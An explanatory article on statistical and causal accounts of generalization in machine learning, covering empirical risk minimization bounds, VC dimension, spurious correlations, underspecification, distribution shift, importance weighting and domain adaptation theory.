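# Statistical and causal accounts of generalization in machine learning

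## What does it mean for a learned model to generalize?

In machine learning, generalization is a model's ability to perform well on cases that were not in its training data. This is the reason for training a model, since the right answers for the training cases are already known. Researchers use the word both when the new cases come from the same setting and when they come from a different one. A hospital's risk score, for example, may be used on next month's patients at the same hospital, or on patients in another country where the machines and record-keeping differ. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) distinguishes between generalizing from one data point to the next and generalizing from one problem to the next, and calls the second much harder. Statistical learning theory gives the standard account of generalization between data points. Causal accounts try to explain when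 a model will still perform well in a new setting.

### The basic vocabulary

Most of the theory concerns supervised learning, in which the learner receives examples with the right answers attached. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives the usual set-up. There is an input $X$, such as a photograph, and a target $Y$, such as the word "cow". A learning algorithm uses a training sample of $n$ pairs $(X_i, Y_i)$ to produce a predictor $f$, a function that takes an input and guesses the target. A predictor is called a classifier if the target is a category, and is more loosely called a model. A loss function $\ell$ measures how bad each guess is. In classification the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and for numerical targets a common choice is the square of the error.

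Behind the examples stands a probability distribution $P$, which says how likely each combination of input and target is. The input need not settle the target. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are male, then a classifier that guesses sex from height alone will be wrong about at least 40% of the people of that height, however long it trains. The risk of a predictor is its average loss over the whole distribution, and the empirical risk is its average loss on the sample:

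$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(Y, f(X))], \qquad R_{\text{emp}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(Y_i, f(X_i)).$$

People can compute the empirical risk from the training data, but not the risk itself, because $P$ is unknown. They instead estimate the risk on a test sample, a set of pairs that the learning algorithm did not use.

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf say that a classifier generalizes well when the gap between its training error and its error on new cases is small. By this definition, even a classifier that is wrong half the time in training and half the time afterwards generalizes well, because the two errors are equal. Work on changed settings often uses the term more loosely, to mean that a model's error on the new cases is low.

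The set-up also assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every case, in training and in testing, is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider this assumption safe for handwritten digits from many writers. It is less safe in drug discovery, where testing whether a compound is useful takes extensive laboratory work. Chemists therefore have labels for only a few compounds, which they chose deliberately, so the labelled compounds poorly represent those the model will be applied to.

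### Cows, camels and the background

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment that is the standard illustration of how generalization can fail. A neural network is trained to tell cows from camels using labeled photographs, in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. It reaches a low training error but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned a simple rule that classifies green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

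Suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show a pasture, and 90% of those from a second country do. The colour rule then labels 80% of the cows correctly in the first country and 90% in the second. In a set of pictures from the seaside, where every cow stands on sand, it labels none of them correctly. Only the link between cow and background has changed, so there is no reason to expect a classifier that relied on the animal's shape to get worse.

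Each of these countries is an environment (or domain), a setting with its own data distribution. A test case is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training cases, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift. The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in training but can fail in another environment. A model that relies on it takes a shortcut. More photographs from the same pastures would not remove the correlation, since it is not an accident of a small sample.

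A few exceptions in the training data don't help much either. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, retells the story with a minority of cows on beaches and camels on grassland among the training pictures. The network reaches zero training error by using the colour rule for the majority and memorizing the rest. It then recognizes new cows on grass but misclassifies new cows on beaches. If beach cows are as rare in the test sample as they were in training, these mistakes will barely raise the average test error.

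In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial tagging service. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal, and for another seaside picture it returned "mammal" but not "cow". Because a few pictures are only anecdotal evidence, they also built a systematic test from camera traps, which animals trigger by moving past. A camera trap stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. The test used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on pictures from other days at those locations and on pictures from nine locations that were absent from training.

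| Input to the classifier | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping out most of the background cut errors by more than half, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations as at familiar ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups, so Beery and colleagues thought a change in the animals was unlikely to explain the gap. These figures come from a 2018 image classifier and don't indicate the error rates of current ones. The test problem is still in use. *WildIng* (2026), a paper on recognizing wildlife across regions, combines the American images with others from the Serengeti.

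The usual way of preparing data hides this kind of failure. Arjovsky and colleagues write that shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us." Their example is a well-known collection of handwritten digits, which came from different writers under different conditions. MNIST, the popular version of the collection, mixes the writers evenly between the training and test samples. This brings the two distributions closer together, but it also destroys the information about which features of a digit stay stable from writer to writer.

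### Two answers

On the statistical answer, a model has generalized if it predicts well on fresh draws from the same source, however it does so. The colour rule passes this test as long as the photographs keep coming from the same places, and anyone can check that it does by testing it on held-out data. With enough i.i.d. data and a suitably limited set of candidate predictors, a low training error is guaranteed to carry over to new cases. Much of the appeal of this guarantee is that it needs almost no assumptions about what $P$ looks like. But it covers only new cases drawn from that same $P$, which excludes the beach photographs.

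On the causal account, a model has generalized if it has captured how the data arise, so that it can predict what happens when part of that process changes. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) illustrates this with two genes, A and B, whose activity has the same strong positive correlation with some trait of an organism. Measuring either gene therefore predicts the trait equally well. The correlation is not enough to predict what happens when a laboratory knocks out one of the genes, setting its activity to zero. Knocking out gene A reduces the trait because gene A directly causes it, while knocking out gene B leaves the trait unchanged because the two only share a common cause. Setting a variable from outside in this way is called an intervention, and predicting its result requires some knowledge of what causes what.

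The same model can generalize under one answer and fail to under the other. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing et al., 2012) uses the example of a reported correlation between the number of storks and the human birth rate. A model that takes the number of storks as an input may predict the birth rate well. But if politicians ask whether releasing more storks would raise the birth rate, the i.i.d. assumption does not apply, because releasing storks would change the process that generated the data.

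Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, complain that people often use "statistical" too narrowly, for methods that only model associations among the observed variables. They show that ordinary probability theory can also handle interventions, given a joint model of the world as observed and the world after the intervention, and assumptions about what the two have in common. The statistical and causal answers can therefore both use probability theory, and they differ in what they assume about the source of the data.

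### How the two traditions met

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) says that machine learning and the graphical study of causality "arose and developed separately". Statistical learning theory began in Russia in the 1960s. Vladimir Vapnik, one of its founders, sets out empirical risk minimization (ERM), the rule of choosing the predictor with the lowest average loss on the training sample, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. Judea Pearl came from classic artificial intelligence and developed structural causal models, sets of equations that describe how each variable arises from its direct causes. Bernhard Schölkopf met Vapnik in 1994 and Pearl in 2001, and later wrote the 2012 paper with the storks with colleagues including Dominik Janzing and Jonas Peters. Peters took the work to Zurich, where he, Bühlmann and Meinshausen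 used stability across environments to find causes in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015). Arjovsky and colleagues then sought the same stability in images. Nisha Muktewar and Chris Wallace of Cloudera's Fast Forward Labs note that with images it is hard even to attempt a causal graph linking single pixels to a target.

### Three claims that often run together

Much of the debate since then concerns three claims, which people tend to assert in one breath.

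One claim is that causal models generalize better. Peters and colleagues write that a causal model's predictions usually stay as good when someone intervenes on the inputs, whereas a non-causal model's predictions can become very wrong. This leaves open whether something other than a causal model could bring the same benefit.

Another claim is that good generalization requires a causal model. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) argues that robustness to changed conditions requires a causal model of the environment, not just associations. "Good generalization" can only mean good performance out of distribution here, because the colour rule contains little or no causal knowledge and still does well on new photographs from the same pastures.

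The last claim is that ordinary training cannot produce a causal model. Pearl argues that a system that only optimizes some property of the observed data cannot reason about interventions, whatever that property is. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states this claim strongly, calling the limit a mathematical impossibility that neither more data nor a larger model can overcome. The claim depends heavily on what counts as ordinary training. The data may be passive measurements of a few variables, but they may also include the results of experiments, or text written by people who already know what causes what.

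It is possible to accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone may believe that causal models generalize better but doubt that they are necessary, perhaps because sufficiently varied training data would work as well. Someone else may think both that they are necessary and that ordinary training can produce them, in which case a conventionally trained network that performs well in new environments must have learned a causal model. The pessimistic conclusion that ordinary training can never yield a model robust to new environments requires both that a causal model is necessary and that ordinary training cannot produce one. Each claim also needs different evidence. Comparing causal and conventional methods in unfamiliar environments can show which predict better, but better predictions from the causal methods would not establish that every robust model must be causal, or that ordinary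 training could never produce a causal model.

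## What does empirical risk minimization guarantee, and where does it need the i.i.d. assumption?

Given a set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate predictors, or rules, and a training sample of $n$ cases, empirical risk minimization (ERM) picks

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{H}} R_{\text{emp}}(f).$$

What matters in use is the risk $R(f)$, and the statistical guarantee is a limit on the gap between the two.

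No such limit exists if $\mathcal{H}$ contains every possible rule. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf show this with a classifier that only memorizes. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and the right label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 from 0.5 upwards. The classifier stores every training pair and outputs +1 for any other number. Its training error is zero, so it minimizes the empirical risk, but it mislabels half of all new numbers, the same error rate as random guessing.

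### The bound for a finite set of rules

Suppose that the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and fix a single rule $f$ before looking at any data. Each training case is then like one toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability $R(f)$, and the empirical risk is the share of tosses that did so. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits how often this share strays far from the true probability:

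$$P\big(|R_{\text{emp}}(f) - R(f)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

But ERM chooses its rule after seeing the sample. It keeps whichever candidate did best on that sample, and the best score may be partly luck. If a thousand people each toss a fair coin ten times, at least one of them will probably get ten heads.

The proof therefore needs a statement that covers every rule at once. The union bound provides it: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. With $|\mathcal{H}|$ rules, the probability that any of them has a gap of $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2|\mathcal{H}|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Now choose $\delta$, the acceptable chance of a misleading sample, set this expression equal to $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

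$$|R(f) - R_{\text{emp}}(f)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the logarithm is $\ln(40{,}000) \approx 10.6$. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. A rule that was wrong on 5% of the training cases therefore has a risk between 2.7% and 7.3%, unless the sample was among the 5% for which the bound can fail. The gap would be 1.4 points for a single rule fixed in advance and 3.0 points for a million rules, so it grows slowly with the number of rules. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the logarithm of $|\mathcal{H}|$ as the penalty for searching over the set.

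The bound also shows that the rule ERM chooses is at most 4.6 points worse than the best rule in the set, because the chosen rule may look up to 2.3 points better than it is and the best rule up to 2.3 points worse. If all 1,000 rules are bad, the chosen one will be bad too. A larger set is more likely to contain a good rule but has a wider gap. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between bias and complexity.

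Zhao also gives a stronger result for the case where some rule in the set makes no errors and ERM returns a rule with no training errors. A rule with risk $\varepsilon$ makes no mistakes on $n$ independent examples with probability at most $e^{-n\varepsilon}$. The same union bound then limits the risk to $(\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta))/n$, which is about 0.1% in the example above.

### Infinite sets of rules

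Most sets of rules are infinite, such as the set of straight lines that could separate two kinds of points in a plane, and the formula gives no useful bound when $|\mathcal{H}| = \infty$. But shifting a line slightly usually changes none of the labels, so many of these rules are equivalent in practice. Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced the number of rules with the number of different ways the rules can label a finite set of points.

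Their argument uses a second, hypothetical sample of $n$ cases from $P$, called a ghost sample. If every rule has nearly the same error on both samples, its error on either should be close to its risk. The proof can therefore compare errors on the two samples, which involves only $2n$ points. Rules that give those points the same labels are interchangeable, so the number of label patterns replaces $|\mathcal{H}|$.

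A set of rules shatters $k$ points if, for each of the $2^k$ ways of labelling them, some rule in the set gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension of the set is the largest number of points it can shatter. Straight lines can shatter any three points in a plane that don't lie on one line, but they cannot shatter any four, so their VC dimension is 3. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a set with VC dimension $k$ can produce at most $(eN/k)^k$ label patterns on $N$ points when $N$ exceeds $k$. For lines and 20,000 points, that is fewer than six trillion of the $2^{20{,}000}$ possible patterns, a number with more than 6,000 digits.

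The resulting bound has the same shape as before. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule in the set satisfies

$$R(f) \le R_{\text{emp}}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{C\,[\,k\ln(n/k) + \ln(1/\delta)\,]}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on neither $P$ nor the rules. A finite VC dimension is also necessary for any guarantee of this kind that is to hold whatever $P$ may be. It is not the same thing as a small number of parameters. The rules that label $x$ by the sign of $\sin(ax)$ have a single parameter, $a$, but their VC dimension is infinite, because a fast enough wave can match any labelling of suitably placed points.

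### Networks that can memorize their training data

This explanation works less well for large neural networks. For a network of simple on-off units with $p$ parameters, Zhao shows that the VC dimension is at most of order $p \log p$, so the error bound is informative only when there are at least about as many examples as parameters. Many networks that work well have far more parameters than examples, so their bounds are vacuous, meaning that they exceed 100% error.

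In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether training only reaches a small, simple part of what a network could represent. They replaced every training label in CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, with a random one. A network with 1.6 million parameters still fitted all the training labels, with no change to its training settings. It classified 9.78% of new pictures correctly, about the same as guessing. When trained on the real labels, the same network also fitted all the training data, and it classified 85.75% of new pictures correctly. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels.

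VC dimension is a property of the set of rules, and that set was the same in both CIFAR10 runs. Any bound that depends only on the set must hold in the run with random labels, where the gap was about 90 points, so it cannot explain why the gap was only about 14 points with real labels. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the usual regularization, techniques such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) that discourage complicated fits. Regularization raised accuracy on new pictures to about 89%, but most of that accuracy was there without it. The experiment does not contradict the VC theorem, because the networks do not meet the theorem's condition.

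Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that another long-known bound covers these cases. The derivation above gives every rule an equal share of the permitted failure probability $\delta$. Suppose instead that, before seeing the data, someone assigns each rule a weight $\pi(f)$, with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and gives each rule the share $\delta\,\pi(f)$. The union bound works just as well with unequal shares, and yields

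$$R(f) \le R_{\text{emp}}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\pi(f)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The set can now be infinite and can contain rules that fit pure noise, because the bound depends on the set only through the weight of the rule that training produced. If the weights favour rules with short descriptions, then $\ln(1/\pi(f))$ is roughly proportional to the size of the compressed file that stores the network. A network that has memorized random labels cannot be compressed very far, because the file has to contain the labels. The bound can therefore differ between the two runs.

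Researchers have since computed bounds in this family for large networks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists an error bound of 40.9% for an image classifier on ImageNet, where guessing among the 1,000 categories would be wrong 99.9% of the time. *Requential Coding* (2026) reports bounds for language models of different sizes, all trained on two billion tokens (fragments of text). Both the bounds and the measured test loss improved as the models grew.

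Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that this explains why the networks generalize. A compression bound is tight only when the rules that fit the data are compressible, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this will be true of real data. Their objection to the explanation is fair, but it doesn't undermine the guarantee. Once someone has compressed a particular network and calculated its bound, the bound holds even if nobody knows why the compression worked. They also remark that the i.i.d. assumption is not in dispute here. Both sides assume that new cases come from the training distribution.

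### Where the i.i.d. assumption enters

The proof uses the two parts of the i.i.d. assumption for different purposes. Independence makes the sample average likely to be near its expected value. Suppose the 10,000 photographs come from camera traps that take 100 almost identical frames each time an animal walks past. A rule that gets one frame wrong will get the whole burst wrong, so there are effectively only 100 independent observations. Putting $n = 100$ in the formula widens the gap from 2.3 points to 23.

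The bound needs the assumption of identical distribution because the risk $R(f)$ is an average over $P$, the distribution that supplied the training sample. The bound applies to future cases only if they also come from $P$.

To see how the two parts separate, let $Q$ be the distribution that the model meets in use, and write $R_P$ and $R_Q$ for the risks under each. Then

$$R_Q(f) - R_{\text{emp}}(f) = \big[R_P(f) - R_{\text{emp}}(f)\big] + \big[R_Q(f) - R_P(f)\big].$$

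Every bound so far limits the sampling gap, $R_P - R_{\text{emp}}$. VC dimension extended these bounds to infinite sets of rules, and compression made them useful for large networks. Theorists can also relax the independence assumption, and Wilson notes that versions for language models allow for dependence between neighbouring tokens. None of these results bounds the shift gap, $R_Q - R_P$, which contains neither the sample size nor the number of rules. Bounding that gap requires an assumption about how $Q$ relates to $P$.

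Suppose the cows and camels example has equal numbers of each animal. The background matches the animal in 95% of the training photographs but in only 5% of the photographs classified later. A rule that uses only the background then has a risk of 5% under $P$ and 95% under $Q$, so the shift gap is 90 points. If the rule made errors on 5% of 10,000 training photographs, the bound for 1,000 rules puts its risk under $P$ between 2.7% and 7.3%. The bound remains correct even when the rule gets almost every photograph from $Q$ wrong, because it applies only to risk under $P$. A million training photographs would reduce the limit on the sampling gap to about 0.2 points but would not change the shift gap.

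A better rule may even have been available to ERM. Suppose that a rule based on the animal's shape is wrong 10% of the time under both distributions. With enough data, ERM will not select it, because the other rule's training error is only 5%. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure, meaning that the best predictor for the training distribution has to use the spurious correlation. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the ink was informative in the training pictures, but the classifier would be used before anyone had drawn them.

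### Many predictors with the same risk

If the shape rule were also wrong on 5% of the training distribution, the two rules would have equal risk, and ERM would give no reason to prefer either. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Those predictors may behave very differently on data from other distributions, but the guarantee applies equally to all of them, so it can't be used to choose among them.

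They illustrate this with a standard epidemic model, which has a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period $D$. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and early case counts can only be used to estimate this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with an infectious period of ten days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a transmission rate of 0.7 with a period of two days, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But if nothing else changes, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, compared with under 5% with the second.

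To look for the same effect in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. The researchers also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first learned from a much bigger image collection. The BiT copies shared this first stage and differed only in the random choices made in the last stage. The researchers tested all the networks on ordinary test images, distorted versions of those images, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings.

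| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Every network lost a lot of accuracy under the shift, but the evidence for underspecification is in the standard deviations. Across the ResNet-50 copies, the standard deviation of accuracy was more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict which copies would do well under the shift. On ObjectNet, the standard deviation only doubled for ResNet-50, while it grew about fivefold for BiT.

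Linear models are affected too. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants occur together, and each model used a different selection from the same groups of near-duplicates. All the models did about equally well on British participants in a large health database, but their ranking on this group had a correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on participants the study classed as non-British.

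These experiments are from 2020 and used networks that are small by current standards, but later work has found the same pattern. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which the alternative rules are known. They trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to accept or reject strings of parentheses. A network could classify the training data correctly either by checking that there were as many opening as closing parentheses, or by checking that they were properly nested. The training data contained no strings for which the two rules give different answers, such as ")(". All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. When tested on strings for which the rules give different answers, most networks behaved according to one rule or the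 other, depending on their depth, weight decay and the seed. A few single-layer networks judged the new strings by their first symbol alone. They could not have been relying on that shortcut in training, where it gives the wrong answer for half of the strings that should be rejected.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a two-billion-parameter model for speech recognition six times, using 460 hours of recorded audiobooks. All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could affect little more than the order of the training data and the random masking of units during training. The word error rates of the six runs were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out audiobooks, but spread over 8.57 points on Common Voice, another collection of recordings. The run with the best audiobook score, which the usual validation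 procedure would have selected, did worst on Common Voice. Six runs are not many, and the spread on Common Voice was 2.66 points when they repeated the experiment with three runs of a larger model.

Underspecification is in one respect easier to deal with than a structural failure, where avoiding the shortcut means accepting a higher risk on the training distribution. When several predictors have equal risk on that distribution, we can choose the one that behaves well elsewhere without increasing that risk. But we have to base the choice on something other than i.i.d. performance, such as a test under changed conditions or knowledge of the subject.

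### Training on data from several environments

A common response to both problems is to collect data from many environments, pool them and run ERM on the whole. The theorem applies to such a pool without any change. It makes no assumption about the shape of $P$, so $P$ can be a mixture in which environment $e$ supplies a share $w_e$ of the cases. The risk on the mixture is the weighted average of the separate risks,

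$$R_{\text{mix}}(f) = \sum_e w_e R_e(f),$$

and ERM on the pool guarantees that this average is close to the lowest that any rule in the set can achieve.

Empirical risk minimization guarantees much less about any single environment than about the average across environments. Since no risk is negative, $R_e(f)$ can be at most $R_{\text{mix}}(f)/w_e$, where $w_e$ is the environment's share of the data. If the average error is 5% and a small hospital supplies a tenth of the data, the error at that hospital could be as high as 50% if the model makes no errors elsewhere. For a hospital that supplied no data, the inequality gives no limit.

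Pooling data from different sources can stop ERM from choosing a shortcut. Suppose ERM can classify photographs by background or by shape. The background rule is wrong 5% of the time in one country and 95% of the time in another, while the shape rule is wrong 10% of the time in both. If each country supplies half of the photographs, the background rule is wrong on 50% of the pool, so ERM chooses the shape rule. If the first country supplies 95% of them, the background rule is wrong on only 9.5% of the pool, so ERM chooses it instead. The outcome depends on the proportions in the pool, which often reflect whose data were easiest to get. Benchmark experiments are needed to measure how well pooled ERM does in practice.

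A guarantee for new environments would need the i.i.d. assumption to hold for the environments themselves, meaning that they are drawn independently from a fixed population. The sample size in the formula would then be the number of environments, regardless of how many cases each one supplied. With five hospitals and the same 1,000 rules, the formula gives a gap of 103 percentage points.

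## What can be guaranteed when the test distribution differs?

A guarantee for a new distribution $Q$ must bound the shift gap, $R_Q(f) - R_P(f)$, where $P$ is the training distribution. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is impossible if $Q$ can be any distribution. Every theorem on the subject therefore assumes that something about $P$ also holds for $Q$.

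### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

The joint distribution of input and target factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y).$$

The usual names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Medical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | A hospital has older patients, but patients with the same age and test results run the same risk as elsewhere. |
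| Label shift | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | Flu becomes more common in winter but causes the same symptoms. |
| Concept shift | $P(Y \mid X)$ | Possibly $P(X)$ | Doctors start to diagnose high blood pressure at a reading of 130 instead of 140, so a patient with a reading of 135 gets a different label. |

Label shift usually changes $P(Y \mid X)$ as well, but the change can be calculated. Suppose a flu test is positive for 90% of people with flu and 10% of people without it. If 5% of those tested have flu, a positive result means a 32% chance of flu. If half of them have it, the same result means a 90% chance. A doctor who knows the new rate of flu can make this correction with Bayes' rule.

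The name for a shift also depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole image, moving cows from pasture to beach is a covariate shift, because a cow on a beach is still labelled a cow. For a classifier that uses only the background colour, the same move is a concept shift, because sand used to indicate camels and now indicates cows. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) add in *When Shift Happens* that a change in a hidden confounder, an unobserved variable that influences both the inputs and the target, can cause all of these shifts at once.

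### Reweighting the training data

Under covariate shift, the training sample contains the right relationship between input and target but has the wrong mix of inputs. Importance weighting corrects the mix by counting some training cases more heavily than others. The risk under $Q$ is

$$R_Q(f) = \sum_{x,y} Q(x)\,Q(y \mid x)\,\ell(y,f(x)) = \sum_{x,y} P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,P(y \mid x)\,\ell(y,f(x)) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(X)\,\ell(Y,f(X))\big],$$

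where $w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)$. The second step replaces $Q(y \mid x)$ with $P(y \mid x)$, which is exactly what covariate shift permits, and multiplies and divides by $P(x)$. A learner can then minimize the weighted average loss on the training sample. This requires no labels from $Q$, since unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the weights.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 training patients, of whom 800 are under 60. A model misdiagnoses 40 of the younger patients (5%) and 50 of the 200 older ones (25%), so its error is 9%. At a second hospital, only 30% of patients are under 60. The weights are $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$ for younger patients and $0.7/0.2 = 3.5$ for older ones, and the weighted error is

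$$\frac{40 \times 0.375 + 50 \times 3.5}{1000} = 19\%.$$

This is the error to expect at the second hospital. Another model, wrong on 12% of patients in each age group, would have a higher ordinary training error but a lower weighted error.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. In this example, the 200 older patients carry 70% of the total weight, and by a standard formula (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares) the sample gives only about as much precision as 390 equally weighted patients. If only one of the 1,000 patients were older, that patient would have a weight of 700 and could determine most of the result.

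The method fails if the first hospital has no older patients, because $P(x)$ is then zero for the whole group and the ratio is undefined. Applying the formula to the remaining patients would give each a weight of 0.3 and leave out the older 70% of the second hospital's patients. The estimated error would be 1.5%, when the true figure is 19%.

This kind of gap is common with high-dimensional inputs. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that such inputs often contain details that distinguish the two distributions but are irrelevant to the label, which makes overlap less likely. For example, if the training photographs show cows only in pastures, reweighting them cannot add examples of cows on beaches.

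### When reweighting is unnecessary

Covariate shift does not always require a correction. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) studied maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the training labels most probable. This is ERM with the label's negative log-probability as the loss. They assumed the model is well-specified, meaning some setting of its parameters gives the true $P(Y \mid X)$.

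Under this assumption and some regularity conditions, unweighted maximum likelihood on the training data is minimax optimal: no algorithm has a better worst-case error by more than a constant factor. For a model with $d$ parameters and a large enough sample, the excess risk under $Q$ (the risk above that of the true parameters) is, with high probability, at most

$$c\,\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\mathcal{I}_Q\,\mathcal{I}_P^{-1}\big)\,\ln(d/\delta)}{n},$$

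where $c$ is a constant. $\mathcal{I}_P$ and $\mathcal{I}_Q$ are Fisher information matrices, which measure how strongly data from each distribution constrain the parameters. The inverse $\mathcal{I}_P^{-1}$ therefore describes how uncertain the estimated parameters are after training, and $\mathcal{I}_Q$ describes how much errors in them matter under the new distribution.

In a linear regression with ten inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in training, the trace is 10 without a shift. If the mean of the inputs moves a distance of 10 and their spread stays the same, the trace rises to $10^2 + 10 = 110$, so the same bound requires eleven times as many examples. The importance weights are unbounded here, but the method doesn't use them. A correct formula fitted in one region remains correct in another, and weighting would only waste information about its parameters.

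If the model is misspecified, however, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve, the best fit depends on where the inputs lie. Ordinary maximum likelihood finds the best line for the training region, while weighted maximum likelihood finds the best one for the new region. Ge and colleagues prove that in some cases ordinary maximum likelihood never reaches the right answer, however large the sample, but the weighted version does.

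They argue that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well-specified. Reddy and colleagues reply that this rarely holds in real problems, because hidden confounders shift. The theorem also requires the training data to determine the parameters, a condition that fails in underspecified problems.

### A bound based on unlabelled data

Another approach drops the assumption that $P(Y \mid X)$ stays fixed. In domain adaptation, a learner has labelled data from $P$ and usually only unlabelled data from $Q$, such as a spam filter's labelled training emails and a new user's unsorted inbox. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for two-class problems every rule $f$ in a set $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

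$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

The first term is the risk on the training distribution, which the learner can estimate in the usual way.

The second term measures how differently the rules in $\mathcal{H}$ behave on the two sets of inputs. Half the divergence is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules, between how often the two rules disagree under $P$ and how often they disagree under $Q$. Disagreement does not depend on the true labels, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the divergence if $\mathcal{H}$ has a finite VC dimension. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes the estimate as essentially the result of training a classifier to tell the two samples apart. It also gives an example where a linear classifier fails to separate the samples but a nonlinear one separates them fairly well, so a richer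 set of rules can give a larger divergence for the same data.

The last term is the best joint error,

$$\lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big[R_P(h) + R_Q(h)\big].$$

It is small only if a single rule works well in both places.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the rule that achieves the minimum. If $f$ is wrong on some case, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $R_Q(f) \le R_Q(h^*) + Q(f \ne h^*)$. The divergence limits how much more often the two rules can disagree under $Q$ than under $P$. They can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so $P(f \ne h^*) \le R_P(f) + R_P(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

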